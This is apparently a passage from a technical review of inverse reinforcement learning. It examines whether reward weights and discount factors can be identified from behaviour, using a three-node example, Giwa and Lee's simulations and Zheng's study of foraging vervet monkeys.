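A hundred paths are plenty to reject the zero reward and give fairly good evidence against a patient agent, but they are almost useless for deciding whether the agent gives later rewards a little weight or none. The average log-likelihoods for γ = 0.1 and γ = 0 differ by only 0.00054 per path, so it takes about 3,500 paths for the average evidence to reach the threshold of a standard two-sided test at the 5% level. With that many paths, the test would detect the difference only about half the time, and an 80% chance of detecting it would take about 7,200 paths. With 100 paths, the standard error of the estimated γ is about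 0.29, nearly three times the true value of 0.1.

Assuming a wrong γ can also make the zero reward the best fit. Suppose another agent takes the three paths with probabilities 0.307, 0.600 and 0.093. At γ = 0.1, its average feature total is 0.307 + 0.1 × 0.600 = 0.367, the same as for uniformly random paths. An analyst who assumes γ = 0.1 would therefore infer a zero reward, even though the agent reaches node 3 on more than 90% of its trips. At γ = 0.9, the agent's total is 0.847, compared with 0.633 for uniformly random paths, so the best-fitting weight is positive.

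All of these calculations assume that entering node 3 is worth the same from node 1 as from node 2. That shared weight lets the observer infer γ. If the two moves had separate weights w₁ and w₂, the ratio of p₂ to p₃ would determine only the product γw₂, and any γ above 0 would fit with a suitable w₂. For the same reason, the trajectory likelihood can't separate the patient and impatient agents of the four-state example, however decisively it rejects the zero reward. Giwa and Lee acknowledge that different combinations of parameters can produce the same likelihood, which they count as a further source of ambiguity in IRL.

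### Random paths and random steps

An agent can behave randomly in more than one way, and one with no preferences might well flip a fair coin at each node. In Zheng's example, it would go straight to node 3 half the time and take each of the other two paths a quarter of the time. The formulas above then give w = log 2 ≈ 0.69 and γ = 0, so the agent would look like one that values reaching node 3 and disregards future rewards.

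Ziebart and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which three equally rewarding paths lead from A to B and two of them share their first step. Their model gives each path a probability of one third. A model that assigns probabilities action by action gives 50% to the path that doesn't share its first step and 25% to each of the others. They consider this a defect because paths with equal rewards should have equal probabilities.

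Their taxi data offer some support. They fitted both kinds of model to GPS records of 25 Pittsburgh drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles, and compared predictions on held-back trips. The most likely path under the maximum-entropy model matched 78.8% of the driver's actual route by distance, against 77.3% for the action-based model. The average log-probability of the held-back routes was −6.85 against −7.91, so a typical route was nearly three times as probable under the maximum-entropy model. The maximum-entropy model therefore predicted taxi routes better, but this is much weaker evidence about how an agent without preferences would behave, because taxi drivers have destinations. To save computation, the researchers also considered only a limited class of reasonably good paths, which changes what "uniformly random" means.

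In Zheng's example the choice makes a large difference. The coin-flipping agent has a mean log-likelihood of −0.996, which is much closer to that of the true parameters than the −1.099 of uniformly random paths. Over 100 paths, the likelihood of the true parameters is only 2.4 times that of the coin-flipping agent, but about 70,000 times that of the uniform model. Most of the apparent evidence for a nonzero reward is therefore evidence that the agent doesn't choose uniformly among paths.

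The list also depends on how the analyst draws the map. If the direct road from node 1 to node 3 has two lanes and the analyst records them as separate actions, there are four paths instead of three. The same behaviour then gives w = 0.31 and γ = 0.33, since part of the traffic on the direct road now needs no explanation in terms of reward. An estimate of the agent's patience has more than tripled because of a bookkeeping decision. (The policy likelihood, which works with single actions, treats randomness differently and can lead to a different γ.)

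### Reward scale and temperature

So far the temperature has been 1. With another temperature λ, a path's probability is proportional to exp(U(τ)/λ), so doubling both the reward and the temperature leaves every path's probability the same. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025) therefore sets the temperature to 1 "without loss of generality". *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) does the same for soft-optimal agents and notes that its results extend easily to other values.

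Unlike the Ng and Russell condition, the likelihood determines the reward's scale, but only in units of the temperature. If we keep λ = 1 and γ = 0.1 in Zheng's example and double w to 2, the predicted probabilities become 0.769, 0.127 and 0.104, and the mean log-likelihood falls to −1.090, hardly better than for zero reward. But w = 2 with λ = 2 fits exactly as well as the original parameters. An analyst who estimates a weight of 2 for one monkey and 1 for another therefore can't tell whether the first cares twice as much about food or is half as erratic.

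The estimate of γ doesn't have this problem, because changing the temperature divides both logarithms in the formula by the same number, which cancels. But a higher temperature makes the agent more erratic, which brings its path frequencies closer together, so the estimate needs more data.

Raising the temperature without limit is equivalent to shrinking the reward to zero, so the likelihood can't be used to distinguish an agent with no preferences from one that chooses at random. If the agent goes straight to node 3 on every trip, the likelihood keeps rising towards 1 as w grows, so no finite weight is best. This happens for every γ below 1, so in Zheng's example an agent that never varies its path reveals no more about its discount factor than one that picks paths at random. Scaling up the observed-action reward has the same effect for any deterministic policy, provided the features can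 express that reward and γ is above 0.

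## Estimating the reward and the discount factor together

In the three-node example, an observer can calculate w and γ from the path frequencies with two logarithms. Larger problems have no such formula, so Giwa and Lee use gradient ascent to look for the pair with the highest likelihood. They start from a random guess and repeatedly change both parameters by a small amount in the direction that increases the likelihood.

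### The algorithm

As before, the slope of the average log-likelihood in w is the observed feature total minus the total expected under the current guess. The slope in γ has the same form. A reward at step t enters U(τ) with the factor γᵗ, whose derivative is tγᵗ⁻¹, so the two slopes are

$$\nabla_w=\hat f_\gamma-\sum_\tau P(\tau)\,f_\gamma(\tau)$$

$$\nabla_\gamma=\hat g-\sum_\tau P(\tau)\,g(\tau),\qquad g(\tau)=\sum_t t\,\gamma^{t-1}\,w\cdot\phi(s_t)$$

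where ĝ is the average of g over the recorded paths. If the agent collects more late reward than the current guess predicts, the second slope is positive and γ goes up. An immediate reward has weight zero here, since discounting doesn't touch it. At γ = 0.9 the heaviest weights fall on rewards nine or ten steps away. At γ = 0.1 the next step has weight 1, the one after it 0.2, and the rest almost nothing.

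In the three-node example, only the path 1 → 2 → 3 has a delayed reward, so the slope in γ is w × (observed frequency − predicted frequency) for that path. With a guess of w = 1 and γ = 0.5, the predicted frequency is 0.307. The agent with γ = 0.1 takes the path with frequency 0.229, so the slope is −0.078 and the estimate of γ falls toward 0.1.

The sums run over all feasible paths, whose number grows exponentially with their length. The algorithm avoids listing them by tracking P_t(s), the probability of being in state s at step t. Each round has four steps:

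1. Solve the soft Bellman equations for the current w and γ, which gives a policy π.
2. Set P₀ to the observed distribution of starting states and carry it forward with P_{t+1}(s′) = Σ P_t(s) π(a|s) p(s′|s,a), summing over s and a.
3. Multiply these frequencies by the features and by γᵗ or tγᵗ⁻¹ to get the predicted totals, and subtract those from the observed ones.
4. Add a small multiple of each slope, set by a learning rate α, to w and γ.

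Giwa and Lee also add a penalty that keeps γ between 0 and 1.

The second step is where Zheng corrected the earlier work. Ziebart and colleagues didn't discount, so they could add up the visits to each state over the whole trip and keep only the total. With discounting, a visit at step 0 and a visit at step 5 have different weights, and the algorithm has to store them separately. Suppose that someone pooled the visits in the three-node example and used the total at every step. The agent enters node 3 on its first move with probability 0.564 and on its second with probability 0.229, or 0.793 altogether. Even at the true parameters, the slope in γ would come out as 0.229 − 0.793 = −0.564 instead of zero, and the search would walk away from the right answer. (Zheng's own loop has a slip as printed. It starts at t = 1 and so never fills in P₁, but starting it at t = 0 fixes this.)

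Zheng also tries an alternating version, which takes several steps in w with γ fixed and then several in γ with w fixed. Zheng hopes that at least the problem in w will be easy, because it is concave. Both versions use a stationary policy in the second step, which only approximates the path probabilities in the formulas, so neither maximizes exactly the likelihood it was derived from.

### Does the likelihood have a single peak?

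If the likelihood were jointly concave in w and γ, gradient ascent would be as safe here as it is for w alone. Giwa and Lee assert that it is jointly concave when the rewards are non-negative. They draw no conclusion for a mix of positive and negative rewards, but say that adding a positive constant to every reward restores concavity.

Zheng looked for a proof and didn't find one. The second derivative in γ can have either sign, depending on the demonstrations. Zheng then examined U(τ) alone. With a single weight, its matrix of second derivatives is

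$$\begin{pmatrix}0 & b\\ b & c\end{pmatrix},\qquad b=\sum_t t\gamma^{t-1}\phi(s_t)$$

The determinant is −b², so unless b is zero the matrix has one positive and one negative eigenvalue, and U is neither convex nor concave. Joint concavity therefore looks unlikely, but it is still possible because the likelihood is the difference between U and log Z, and their curvatures might cancel.

A small example shows that the log-likelihood is not jointly concave in the reward and the discount factor. Let an agent choose between two paths of equal length, where the first gives a reward of w on the second step and the other gives nothing. The probability of the first path depends only on the product wγ. If the agent takes it 70% of the time, the likelihood is highest wherever wγ = log(7/3) ≈ 0.847, such as at w = 0.94 with γ = 0.9, or at w = 8.47 with γ = 0.1. If the log-likelihood were concave, the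 point halfway between these two, w = 4.71 with γ = 0.5, would fit at least as well. But the predicted probability of the first path there is 91%, and the mean log-likelihood is −0.797, compared with −0.611 at either end and −0.693 for a zero reward.

The claim fails in this example even though all the rewards are non-negative, which is the case it was meant to cover. Adding a constant to every reward, as proposed, doesn't fix this, because it leaves the likelihood of equal-length paths unchanged.

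Both versions of the search stop at the first point they reach on a ridge like this one. For example, the alternating version adjusts w until wγ = 0.847. The slope in γ is then zero, so the search returns the γ it started with.

The likelihood can also have false peaks. For the three-node agent that reaches node 3 on more than 90% of its trips, the best fit has a positive weight and γ at its upper limit of 1, with a mean log-likelihood of −0.938. But a search in small steps from w = −0.1 and γ = 0.05 moves to γ = 0 and stops at w = −0.12, with a log-likelihood of −1.097. Someone relying on that search would conclude that the agent mildly dislikes node 3 and ignores the future. Running the search from several starting points helps guard against this. It also reveals any ridge, because runs on a ridge end at different values of γ that fit equally well.

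### Simulations with a known discount factor

Giwa and Lee tested their method on simulated agents with known discount factors. The first environment is a 5 × 5 grid where the agent can move in four directions or stay put. They picked a reward and a γ, solved for the optimal policy, sampled trajectories from it, and ran the search from random starting values between 0 and 1.

For sparse rewards, the estimated γ was generally within 0.02 of the true one, and the best action under the fitted parameters differed from the agent's in at most two states. For dense rewards, the error in γ was within 0.03. In one dense case with a true γ of 0.8, the estimate was 0.79 from 150 samples and 0.80 from 240, and the reward estimate also improved, but this is only one pair of runs, and a change of 0.01 could easily be chance.

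Object-World is a larger grid of 121 states, where the reward depends on the distance to coloured objects. The true reward isn't linear in the features, but they fitted a linear one. From 200 samples they recovered a γ of 0.45 exactly and estimated 0.88 as 0.89. The fitted reward was most accurate in the non-negative regions. They also simulated an underpowered car that has to rock its way out of a valley, with position and speed divided into 400 states. Two more runs, apparently on this problem, recovered the true γ values of 0.55 and 0.95.

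These results are impressive for such an ambiguous problem, but they are hard to reconcile with how Giwa and Lee describe the data. A hard-optimal agent keeps the same policy over a range of discount factors. The agent in the four-state example takes the detour at any γ above 2/3, so its trajectories at 0.7 and at 0.95 are identical, and no method could estimate both values to within 0.02. For errors that small at every γ, the optimal policy would have to change at least 24 times as γ goes from 0 to 1. This is implausible for a grid with a few rewarding squares, where an agent mostly takes the same route to the nearest good square however patient it is. The results would make more sense if the trajectories came from a soft-optimal policy, because the choice frequencies would then carry more information. Giwa and Lee also say they report only a few of their experiments, so it is hard to tell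 how typical these results are.

They also claim that, with a sparse reward, the estimates of the reward and γ both converge to their true values as the sample grows. The two-path example contradicts this, since it has only one non-zero reward and no amount of data determines γ.

The simulations also favour the method because the agents and the fitted model both multiplied rewards by γᵗ, so a correct answer always existed. Real animals and people may discount differently. For example, someone who divides a reward by 1 + t after a delay of t steps treats a one-step delay as if γ were 0.5 and a ten-step delay as if γ were 0.79, so any single estimate of γ depends on which delays are in the data. Skalse and Abate call it a serious limitation that research on the ambiguity of IRL had considered only exponential discounting. In *Discount Factor Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Giwa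 and Lee leave tests on real behaviour for later work and suggest studying how much real-world data the method needs.

### Vervet monkeys foraging alone

Zheng's thesis applies the corrected algorithm to data on wild vervet monkeys. Field researchers placed five platforms in a pentagon with 5-metre sides. Four platforms held three corn kernels each, and the fifth held half a banana in a container. Observers wrote down the order in which a monkey visited the platforms. Of 782 trials with a single monkey, 753 were complete.

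In Zheng's MDP, a state consists of the monkey's current platform and the set of platforms that still have food, which makes 80 states. The monkey can move to any platform or stay where it is. The reward for a move is

$$r=w_1\cdot\text{food}-w_2\cdot\text{distance}$$

Banana has a food value of 1 and corn 0.05, because the monkeys preferred banana by about twenty to one in separate choice tests. The distance is 5 metres to a neighbouring platform and 8.09 metres to the others. Staying put has a fixed penalty, and the temperature is 1. The model starts with the monkey already on a platform and leaves out the choice of the first one, so by symmetry there are only three starting positions.

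Zheng compared joint gradient ascent, the alternating version, and a random search that draws parameters and keeps the best. The next table gives the results when each starting position has its own parameters. The last column is the average log-probability of a whole trial in the 20% of the data that Zheng held back. In both columns, joint ascent ranks first, the alternating version second, and random search third.

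| Start | Trials | Estimated γ | Test log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next to the banana | 183 | 0.990 / 0.982 / 0.969 | −2.52 / −2.62 / −2.55 |
| Two platforms away | 458 | 0.980 / 0.983 / 0.960 | −2.57 / −2.60 / −2.75 |
| On the banana platform | 112 | 0.990 / 0.990 / 0.970 | −3.43 / −3.43 / −3.50 |

With one set of parameters for all three starts, the estimates of γ were 0.986, 0.990 and 0.956. Zheng concludes that monkeys foraging alone are very farsighted. The fitted model's most probable route is usually a lap around the pentagon, which the monkeys also tended to make.

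Random choice among the remaining platforms provides a benchmark for the test scores. It makes all 24 orders equally likely, so each has a log-likelihood of −3.18. The fitted models score better than this for the first two starts, where they make a typical trial almost twice as probable. They score worse for monkeys that started on the banana platform, presumably because the model assigns probability to staying put and to returning to empty platforms, which the solo monkeys never did.

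When each start had its own parameters, random search with sixty samples did about as well as the gradient methods. On the harder problem, where the starts shared parameters, it did much worse, scoring −3.53, −3.65 and −4.11 on the three starts, against −2.67, −2.62 and −3.45 for joint gradient ascent.

### What pushes the estimate towards 1

The estimates of w₁ mostly reflect its starting values. Every run started with w₁ between 10 and 11, and all twelve estimates lie between 10.1 and 10.8. Random search only drew values between 10 and 11. The gradient methods could have left that range, but not quickly. The learning rate for w₁ was apparently 0.05, and the observed and predicted food totals typically differed by about 0.02 on the test data, so sixty steps would move w₁ by about 0.06.

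This matters because w₁ and γ do nearly the same job in the model. A monkey next to the banana can go around the pentagon either way. One direction reaches the banana on the first move and the other on the fourth, and all the moves are 5 metres long, so the distances cancel. Under the trajectory likelihood, the log-odds of the banana-first direction are

$$0.95\,w_1\,(1-\gamma^3)$$

The joint estimates of w₁ = 10.62 and γ = 0.99 give odds of about 1.35 to 1, as do w₁ = 1 and γ = 0.88. For a monkey that starts two platforms away, the log-odds are 0.95w₁γ(1 − γ), and the two pairs give odds of 1.105 and 1.106. The direction of the lap is the main choice these monkeys make about timing, but we can hardly tell from it whether a monkey values bananas highly and is very patient or values them moderately and is less patient.

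With w₁ held near 10.6, however, the model can fit the monkeys' choices only with a γ close to 1. At γ = 0.9, it predicts that the same monkey would choose the banana-first direction about 15 times as often as the other, but the real monkeys only mildly preferred it.

Other behaviour does provide information about w₁. A monkey with a low w₁ should sometimes fail to collect the banana. None of these monkeys did, but Zheng had removed the incomplete trials. The proper check would be to fix γ at a series of values and refit the weights at each one, but Zheng's plots of the likelihood against γ keep the weights at their fitted values. For monkeys that started next to the banana, the curve rises to a peak at about 0.98. It is convex up to about 0.6 and concave after that, which confirms that the likelihood isn't concave in γ. For monkeys that started on the banana platform, the curve rises all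 the way to 0.99, so their estimated γ is the highest value Zheng considered.

Zheng also tried other starting weights, including some that made corn worth the walk, but they all moved towards values that made it not worth the walk. Under the joint estimates from the first starting point, an adjacent banana is worth about 6.2 after the penalty for walking, while adjacent corn is worth −3.9. Zheng found this surprising and suggested that the monkeys care only about the banana, or that the model needs an option to leave. The negative value may instead be arbitrary. If all the paths have the same number of moves, adding 5 to the reward for every action would make adjacent corn worth 1.1 without changing the probability of any path. In that case, we can't tell from the trajectory likelihood whether a monkey likes corn enough to walk for it.

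A monkey could also walk in a circle without being farsighted. *Vervet monkeys use paths consistent with context‐specific spatial movement heuristics* considers simple route rules, such as following the outer edge of the array. A monkey that followed this rule and picked its direction at random would have log-odds of zero. With w₁ near 10, the formula above would give it a γ of 1, which means perfect patience, even though it doesn't plan at all.

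The model leaves out the monkeys' first choice, which might have been the most informative about patience. Zheng shows that if food and distance also governed that choice, and all platforms were equally far from the monkey, the best plan at any γ below 1 would begin with the banana. Only 15% of the trials began that way, less than the 20% expected from random choice. Zheng explains that the monkeys arrived from different directions and may have taken the closest platform, or avoided the banana because they were bad at opening the container. That is reasonable, but leaving out the first choice means that the estimates rest on choices made after the monkeys had already taken the banana or passed it up. The layout matters as well. In a different experiment on vervets at Nabugabo in Uganda, *Challenging the contest vs. scramble dichotomy in social competition* found that the monkeys fairly consistently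 started at the most rewarding platform, despite having to walk past a nearer one.

The 753 trials are also less evidence than they seem. *Monkeys who experience more feeding competition utilize social information* describes what appears to be the same experiment, conducted between January and April 2019 with one group near Lake Nabugabo. The group had 22 to 25 members, not counting juveniles, which rarely got into the food box. That would be about thirty trials per animal, and a random split puts the same animals in both the training and the test data. A good test score therefore shows that the model predicts these particular monkeys, but it is weaker evidence that the model would predict other vervets.

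### Foraging against a rival

Zheng also fitted the model to trials in which two monkeys competed. If both reach a platform together, the dominant monkey gets the food. Only 126 of the 299 trials were usable, and Zheng used each of them twice, once from each monkey's point of view.

The rival's moves become part of the transition probabilities, which Zheng obtained in two ways. The empirical model uses the observed frequencies of moves between platforms. The other model uses level-k reasoning, from behavioural game theory. A level-0 monkey moves more or less at random, a level-1 monkey plans against a level-0 rival, and a level-2 monkey plans against a level-1 rival. Because transitions were now random, the shortcut with visitation frequencies sometimes sent the search in the wrong direction, so Zheng went back to listing every path.

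| Model | w₁ | Estimated γ | Test log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant, empirical | 10.24 | 0.817 | −7.18 |
| Dominant, level 1 | 10.24 | 0.855 | −6.88 |
| Dominant, level 2 | 10.24 | 0.990 | −7.34 |
| Subordinate, empirical | 10.10 | 0.575 | −7.19 |
| Subordinate, level 1 | 10.10 | 0.576 | −8.00 |
| Subordinate, level 2 | 10.10 | 0.654 | −6.39 |

Zheng takes the model with the best test score for each rank and concludes that dominant monkeys, with a discount factor of 0.855, are more farsighted than subordinate ones, with a discount factor of 0.654. Zheng's explanation is that a subordinate can't count on future food, so it concentrates on what it can get now.

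The difference has the same direction in all three kinds of model, but the estimates of γ are unreliable. For dominant monkeys, changing the assumption about the rival moves γ from 0.855 to 0.990. For subordinates, Zheng's plots show that the likelihood in the empirical and level-1 models is highest at γ = 0.01, not at the reported 0.575 or 0.576. The search either stopped at a lower peak or ran out of steps. The second seems quite possible, since it had only 30 steps and the subordinates' scores were still improving. Again, w₁ barely differs between models of monkeys of the same rank.

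The fitted models also behave differently from the monkeys. They collect 0.69 to 0.88 more units of food per trial, where a whole banana reward counts as 1. When the dominant monkey is next to it, the level-2 subordinate stays on the second corn platform with probability 0.89, whereas real subordinates on that platform stayed a third of the time. The records lack timings, so some of the staying in the data is an artefact. A monkey that spent a long time opening the banana container appears to have decided several times to stay. Zheng calls the competition models prototypes and advises caution in interpreting them.

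Another reason to doubt that the low estimates measure impatience is that they may well reflect fear of a fight. Subordinate monkeys rarely go for the banana, and the obvious reason is that a dominant animal may attack them. The model has no penalty for being attacked, so something else in it must account for an animal with w₁ near 10 leaving the banana alone for the whole trial. A very low γ helps because it removes almost all of the banana's value on every move after the first.

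## Why different maximum-entropy likelihoods give different discount factors

Giwa and Lee's search and Zheng's both start from the trajectory likelihood, which assigns probabilities to whole paths. Many later papers use the policy likelihood, which multiplies the probabilities of individual actions. *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that the two agree when transitions are deterministic, trips have a fixed length and γ is 1. When γ is below 1, they describe different agents, and the same recorded behavior can determine the discount factor under one likelihood but not the other.

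### Discounting the entropy bonus

The policy likelihood comes from maximum causal entropy IRL, which Brian Ziebart developed in 2010 to handle random transitions. Causal entropy measures the randomness in the agent's choices given its state, not the randomness of the environment. Bloem and Bambos extended the method in 2014 to agents with no final step. Herman, Gindele and colleagues summarise the result in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016). The agent follows the soft Bellman equations with discount factor γ, and its policy is stationary, meaning it depends on the state but not on the time.

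The trajectory likelihood also describes an agent that maximises reward plus entropy. With deterministic transitions, the entropy of a distribution over paths is the sum of the entropies of the successive choices. Write r_t for the reward at step t and H_t for the entropy of the choice made there. At temperature 1, the two agents maximise

$$\text{trajectory likelihood:}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\big(\gamma^t r_t+H_t\big)\Big]$$

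$$\text{policy likelihood:}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(r_t+H_t\big)\Big]$$

Both agents discount rewards in the same way, but only the second discounts the entropy bonus. The first agent's rewards therefore shrink relative to its bonus, so at step t it acts as if its temperature were 1/γᵗ. At γ = 0.9, this temperature rises from 1 to 2.9 over ten steps.

Suppose an agent chooses between tea and coffee every morning, coffee is worth 1 more than tea, and today's choice has no effect on tomorrow's. We can't learn anything about the agent's patience from these choices. Under the policy likelihood, the agent picks coffee 73% of the time every morning, whatever its γ. Under the trajectory likelihood with γ = 0.9, it picks coffee 73% of the time on the first morning, 59% of the time ten days later and 53% of the time twenty days later. An analyst who fits the trajectory likelihood will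 therefore infer γ = 1 for someone with steady habits, and will mistake someone who simply becomes more erratic over the month for someone impatient.

Gleave and Toyer say the entropy bonus needs to be discounted to be consistent with discounted rewards, and because the sum might otherwise be infinite for an agent that never stops. An undiscounted bonus has odd effects even on finite trips. In Zheng's three-node example, an agent with w = 1 and γ = 0.1 goes straight to node 3 on 56% of its two-move trips. If the analyst follows it for ten moves instead, the trajectory likelihood predicts only 21%. On the longer trip, staying out of node 3 leaves many more ways to spend the remaining moves, and all of them have full weight in the likelihood, even though a reward ten moves away is worth almost nothing to this agent.

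Gleave and Toyer also state that the trajectory and causal methods are equivalent whenever transitions are deterministic. Their derivation multiplies every entropy term on both sides by γᵗ. The ordinary entropy of a path distribution, which produces the formula exp(U(τ))/Z, has no such factor, so the formula agrees with the causal method only at γ = 1.

### The three-node example under both models

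Zheng uses the three-node example to show that researchers should not treat the two likelihoods as interchangeable. With a reward of w = 1 for entering node 3 and γ = 0.1, the trajectory likelihood gave the direct path, the path through node 2 and the path back to node 1 probabilities of 0.564, 0.229 and 0.207. From the stationary soft-optimal policy, Zheng gets 0.705, 0.208 and 0.087. (Zheng rounds the value of node 1 to 1.35. Without rounding, the figures are 0.704, 0.209 and 0.088.)

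A third version lies between these two. The agent discounts the entropy bonus but knows that the trip ends after two moves. It has no future to consider on its last move, so its policy depends on the time. The next table compares all three versions.

| Model | First move to node 3 | Second move to node 3, from node 2 | Path probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory likelihood | 0.564 | 0.525 | 0.564, 0.229, 0.207 |
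| Policy likelihood, no final step | 0.704 | 0.704 | 0.704, 0.209, 0.088 |
| Policy likelihood, two-move trip | 0.704 | 0.731 | 0.704, 0.216, 0.079 |

The thesis doesn't ask which parameters an observer would recover from the stationary agent, but the calculation is short. Nodes 1 and 2 offer the same choices, so they have the same value V. Node 3 offers neither choice nor further reward, so its value is zero. If p is the probability of moving to node 3, the soft Bellman equations give

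$$\log p=w-V,\qquad \log(1-p)=\gamma V-V$$

The second equation gives V = −log(1−p)/(1−γ). Putting this into the first gives

$$w=\log p-\frac{\log(1-p)}{1-\gamma}$$

For p = 0.704 this becomes

$$w=\frac{0.865+0.351\,\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

So w = 0.865 with γ = 0, w = 1.00 with γ = 0.1, w = 2.08 with γ = 0.5 and w = 11.8 with γ = 0.9 all produce exactly the same policy. A patient agent loses little by entering node 3 one move later, so it needs a much larger reward than an impatient agent to go there immediately 70% of the time. The policy likelihood is equally high for all four pairs, however long the record.

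The trajectory likelihood determines γ here because it has more to work with. It predicts two different numbers, 0.564 for the first move and 0.525 for the second, and the analyst has two unknowns. A stationary policy has only p. (The two-move version of the policy likelihood also determines γ. The log-odds of the last move equal w, and comparing them with the log-odds of the first move then gives γ.)

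A definite answer is not necessarily a correct one. If we fit the trajectory likelihood to the paths of the stationary agent, the formulas from the three-path example give

$$w=\log\frac{0.704}{0.088}\approx2.08,\qquad \gamma=\frac{\log(0.209/0.088)}{\log(0.704/0.088)}\approx0.42$$

The estimate is 0.42 whether the agent has γ = 0 and w = 0.865 or γ = 0.9 and w = 11.8, because the two agents behave identically. More data would make the estimate more precise but no closer to the true γ. The fitted γ reflects how often the agent moves to node 3, not how far ahead it looks. For any stationary agent that moves there more than half the time, the fitted γ lies between 0 and 0.5.

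Only the trajectory likelihood and the two-move version predict a difference between first and second moves, so the record can in principle show which model is wrong. But the difference can be hard to detect. If the agent follows the trajectory likelihood with w = 1 and γ = 0.1, an analyst would need about 4,300 trips to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 0.564 and 0.525 at the 5% significance level.

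The models also predict different behaviour for an agent with no preferences. Under the trajectory likelihood, a zero reward makes all paths equally likely. Under the policy likelihood, an agent with zero reward still collects the entropy bonus, so it avoids places that leave it without a choice. With w = 0 and γ = 0.9, it moves to node 3 only about one time in six. A dislike of node 3 with no weight on the future (w = −1.62, γ = 0) would explain that behaviour equally well. If p is above one half, as it is for the agent with p = 0.704, no γ makes a zero reward fit under the policy likelihood. When p is below one half, some γ always makes it fit perfectly.

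### Two readings of γ in the trajectory likelihood

Zheng noticed that the γ in the trajectory likelihood needn't describe the agent's patience. In one reading, rewards decay with time and the agent doesn't discount them. Entering node 3 gives a reward of 1 on the first move and 0.1 on the second, perhaps because the food there is rotting. Zheng renames the parameter β in this case because it is now a property of the environment. Solving the soft Bellman equations for an undiscounted agent with these rewards gives exactly 0.564, 0.229 and 0.207.

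In the other reading, the reward stays the same and the agent discounts it. Zheng connects this reading to the discounted likelihood of Gleave and Toyer, which raises the probability of each action to the power γᵗ before multiplying:

$$P_\gamma(\tau)=\prod_t\pi_t(a_t|s_t)^{\gamma^t}$$

With the action probabilities from the two-move version of the policy model, the direct path scores 0.704, the path through node 2 scores 0.296 × 0.731^0.1 = 0.286, and the path back to node 1 scores 0.296 × 0.269^0.1 = 0.259. These scores add up to 1.25, so each must be divided by 1.25 to give a probability, and the results are again 0.564, 0.229 and 0.207. Zheng proves that this rescaling works in any deterministic environment with a fixed starting state, and prefers this reading because it keeps γ's usual meaning as a discount factor.

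The algebra is correct, but it doesn't show that a discounting agent of this kind would take the paths with those frequencies. An agent that chooses its actions with the stated probabilities goes straight to node 3 on 70% of its trips, not 56%. The product of the action probabilities is this agent's true probability of taking a path, and the rescaled scores are not. Zheng concludes instead that the product is only an approximation. Fitting the trajectory likelihood to this agent's trips gives γ = 0.46 and w = 2.18, although the true values are 0.1 and 1.

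Interpreting γ as patience is consistent with the path frequencies if the agent discounts rewards but not the entropy bonus. Such an agent's choices would become noisier as a trip goes on, which can be tested in real animals and people. The prediction also depends on when the trip starts. In Zheng's model of the solo monkeys, time starts when the monkey is already on its first platform. An analyst who started it one platform later would be assuming a lower temperature for every later choice.

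Zheng's algorithm mixes the two models by combining slopes from the trajectory likelihood with visits predicted by a stationary policy. Zheng reports that many other studies also use stationary policies because they are easier to compute. This approximation causes errors in the three-node example. Suppose we give the algorithm the exact frequencies 0.564, 0.229 and 0.207, for which the correct answer is w = 1 and γ = 0.1. No stationary policy with a non-zero w can match both the observed features and the observed timing. If the search runs long enough, it ends at γ = 0 and w = 0.26. If we instead give it the stationary agent's frequencies, both slopes are zero at every pair (γ, w) on the curve above, so the answer depends on the starting point. The monkey problem has many more states and may not have such a curve, but its estimates come from the same mixture of models.

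### Why the discounted likelihood cannot choose γ

Gleave and Toyer's discounted likelihood is useful when γ is known. In logarithms, it is the sum of γᵗ log π(a_t|s_t). Since log π = Q − V at temperature 1, and since Q contains the discounted value of the next state, most of the terms cancel when transitions are deterministic:

$$\sum_t\gamma^t\log\pi(a_t|s_t)=\sum_t\gamma^t\big(r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)\big)=U(\tau)-V(s_0)$$

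The value at the end of the trip must be zero, or so far away that discounting makes it negligible. The trajectory likelihood has U(τ) − log Z in the same place. Under both likelihoods, the best weights make the predicted feature totals match the observed ones.

In *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023) describe a family of methods that maximise this discounted sum. They report that for linear rewards and long records, these methods are equivalent to maximum causal entropy IRL. They also note that discounting leaves the optimum unchanged if the model is flexible enough. This makes sense because a policy that matches the agent's choices in every state maximises each term of the sum, whatever its weight. If the features are too crude for an exact match, the weights affect the optimum, and errors about early choices count for more.

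All of this assumes that γ is fixed. The criterion fails if the analyst also maximises over γ. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so a smaller γ shrinks the penalties for all actions after the first and raises the score without improving any prediction. The next table shows this for the stationary agent with p = 0.704, using four pairs that give identical predictions. The scores are averages over trips on which the observer follows the agent until it enters node 3.

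| γ | w | Policy log-likelihood per trip | Discounted log-likelihood per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.865 | −0.864 | −0.608 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | −0.864 | −0.626 |
| 0.5 | 2.08 | −0.864 | −0.713 |
| 0.9 | 11.8 | −0.864 | −0.829 |

The discounted likelihood is highest at γ = 0, where it depends only on the agent's first move. The same would be true if the agent had γ = 0.9. With enough trips, the evidence for γ = 0 would look overwhelming, since the log-likelihood gap between the first and last rows is 0.22 per trip, which gives a likelihood ratio of about four billion over a hundred trips.

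Dividing the score by the sum of the weights doesn't fix the problem. In 70% of two-move trips, the agent reaches node 3 before its second move and is then certain to stay there. Giving the second move more weight therefore improves the average, so the criterion selects γ = 1 instead of γ = 0, again without any change in the predictions.

The remedy is to use γ in the soft Bellman equations but not in the score. Herman and colleagues do this by multiplying the undiscounted probabilities of the starting state, the actions and the transitions. They took γ as given and aimed to learn the transition probabilities together with the reward. But their score is the actual probability of the record, so an analyst can fairly compare it across discount factors. In the three-node example, the scores are equal.

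### Maximising entropy over γ

The maximum-entropy principle gives the form of the likelihood, but using it to choose γ as well would select the discount factor that fits the data worst. This is because the maximum entropy at each γ equals minus the highest average log-likelihood at that γ.

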